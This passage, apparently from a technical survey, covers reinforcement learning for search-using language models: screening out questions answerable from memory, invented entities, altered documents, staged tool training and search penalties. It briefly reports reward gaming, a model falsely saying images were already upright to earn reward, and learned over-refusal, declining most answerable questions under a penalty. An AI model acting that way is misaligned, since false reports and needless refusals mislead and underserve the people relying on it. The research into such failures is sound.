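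The results for missing evidence are less convincing. An exact-match reward can give a point for a guess but never for declining to answer. In three runs with this reward, the model initially declined 47% of questions when the evidence was hidden, but only 3% to 14% within 100 steps. With the reward in the table, it declined 37.6% of these questions, but also 27.8% when the evidence was available. It had learned to be more cautious but was still not very good at recognising when evidence was missing.

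GRPO also creates a problem for this reward because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the advantages are then the same for any size of penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, this led a model to decline 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

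Altered documents may also teach a model to accept false information. A model that learns to prefer an edited passage over a correct memory could also prefer an unreliable website over that memory. Showing the model false copies alongside the original evidence, as Yang and colleagues did, should reduce this risk, but it can't help when the only source is wrong.

### Questions that hide their subject

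A question can also describe its subject indirectly, through several conditions that the answer must meet. A model may know some of the facts but still have to search to put them together. More than one answer may fit, so *Traverse* checks each question against similar entities and plausible wrong answers from earlier search attempts, and discards the question if any of them also meets every condition.

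Models can still answer some questions with complicated wording from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how well models answered BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, without searching. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and Kimi-K2.6 answered 25.5%.

When the researchers let the models search but removed all the supporting documents, the scores fell to 8.0% and 2.3%. Unhelpful search results apparently led the models away from answers they could have remembered. A model can therefore fail a question with search even though it could answer correctly without it, so testing only with search on can't show whether a question can be answered from memory.

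The four ways of making memory useless have different weaknesses:

| Type of question | Why memory fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent facts | The model's training text is older | Newer models will know the facts |
| Invented entities | There was nothing to learn beforehand | The text can be simpler than real pages and may allow shortcuts |
| Altered documents | Memory gives the old answer | The model may learn to trust false pages |
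| Hidden subjects | The model has to combine several facts | The model may still know the answer, or several answers may fit |

The evidence is strongest for training on invented entities, because Kabra and colleagues compared them directly with real questions and measured the advantage of memory afterwards. Altered documents seem better suited to teaching a model to check its sources.

### Training in stages

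A model that can't operate a tool gains nothing from training questions that require it, so several methods teach tool use first and reward the answer later.

Dong and colleagues trained a model to zoom, rotate and draw. In the first stage, the only document pages they used were ones they had rotated or flipped. When they mixed in upright pages, the model often reported that the original image was already upright, because that was the easiest way to earn the reward. Compared with training only on altered pages, training on the mixture lowered the score on rotated and flipped documents from 79.4 to 67.1 and raised the average number of tool calls from 4.26 to 6.98.

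The altered pages stayed in the training set when the reward switched from tool handling to the final answer. This probably helped the model keep using its tools, as it typically did in the second stage. But these pages can't have been enough on their own, because a model trained on the answer reward from the start came to prefer reasoning in text. Even the untrained model scored 50.2 on the test of altered pages, so although it couldn't answer from memory, it could apparently read many of them without turning them.

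Song and colleagues used 350 questions of medium difficulty for the stage that rewarded searching, and saved the difficult ones for the stage that rewarded answers. A Llama model trained without the first stage answered directly instead of using the search engine.

Yang and colleagues first trained a model on demonstrations of finding evidence among false copies. After this step the model still adopted the false claim in 47.2% of cases, and reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 28.9%. With reinforcement learning but no demonstrations, and a simpler version of the reward, the rate was 69.4%. The model apparently needed demonstrations of the right kind of search before a reward could reinforce it.

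Moving to a new training stage doesn't always affect tool use immediately. In R1-Searcher++, a follow-up to R1-Searcher, Song and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. After the switch to reinforcement learning, the number of searches dipped slightly, rose for a while and then levelled off. They suggest that the demonstrations had left the model unlikely to search, and that it gradually learned to search more because searching earned more reward.

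In the follow-up, Song and colleagues aimed to make the model search less, which is the opposite of screening's aim. They gave a bonus to the correct answers that used the fewest searches. They also rewrote retrieved information as reasoning that included no search, and trained the model to reproduce that reasoning. The final model averaged 1.61 searches per question, 30% fewer than R1-Searcher, and was slightly more accurate according to a model acting as judge.

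Training the model to remember retrieved facts explains little of that reduction. Without this training, the average number of searches rose only from 1.74 to 1.84 on one test set and from 2.06 to 2.09 on another. Accuracy fell by 2.0 and 3.4 points respectively, so the remembered facts seem to have improved answers more than they replaced searches.

### Memorised answers and missing signals

Screening works only for models that can answer no more from memory than the model used to screen. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compares two models on 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieval. DeepSeek answered 36.65% in exactly the expected words, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. A set screened with Qwen3-32B could therefore still contain many questions that DeepSeek can answer without retrieval. The reward is the same whether a model memorised the benchmark or learned the facts elsewhere.

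Strict screening can also leave too few correct answers to learn from. Suppose a model searches in 5% of rollouts and is right in 20% of those. If it can't answer without searching, only 1% of its rollouts are correct, and about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Those groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. If demonstrations first raise the search rate to 60%, about 64% of groups will contain a correct answer. This is a reason to teach the model to use the tool first and add the hardest questions later.

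Questions are equally useless if the search engine can't find the evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard Wikipedia copy lacks the evidence for some training questions. The Search-R1 recipe never produced a correct answer to 1,624 of these, or 18% of the whole training set.

When Zhao and colleagues added the missing articles before training, final accuracy improved by 2 to 6 points across four training methods. The improvement nearly disappeared when they trained only on questions whose evidence had already been available, which confirms that the missing articles were the cause. Researchers need to check that the tool can answer a question before concluding that the question requires it.

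A model can also learn to search too often if every training question requires a search, because it never has a reason to answer directly. Ordinary training sets can have the same effect. In the *SAAS* experiments with an answer-only reward, rollouts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50, and about half of all searches eventually came after the model had already found enough evidence.

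Mixing in easy questions won't necessarily prevent unnecessary searches, because an answer-only reward gives the model no reason to answer directly unless doing so is more accurate. A delayed penalty for unnecessary searches can give it a reason. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory, the Search-R1 version searched 82.8% of the time, while the version trained with the delayed penalties in *SAAS* searched 45.9% of the time. The *SAAS* version was also more accurate overall, at 48.7% compared with 42.9%.
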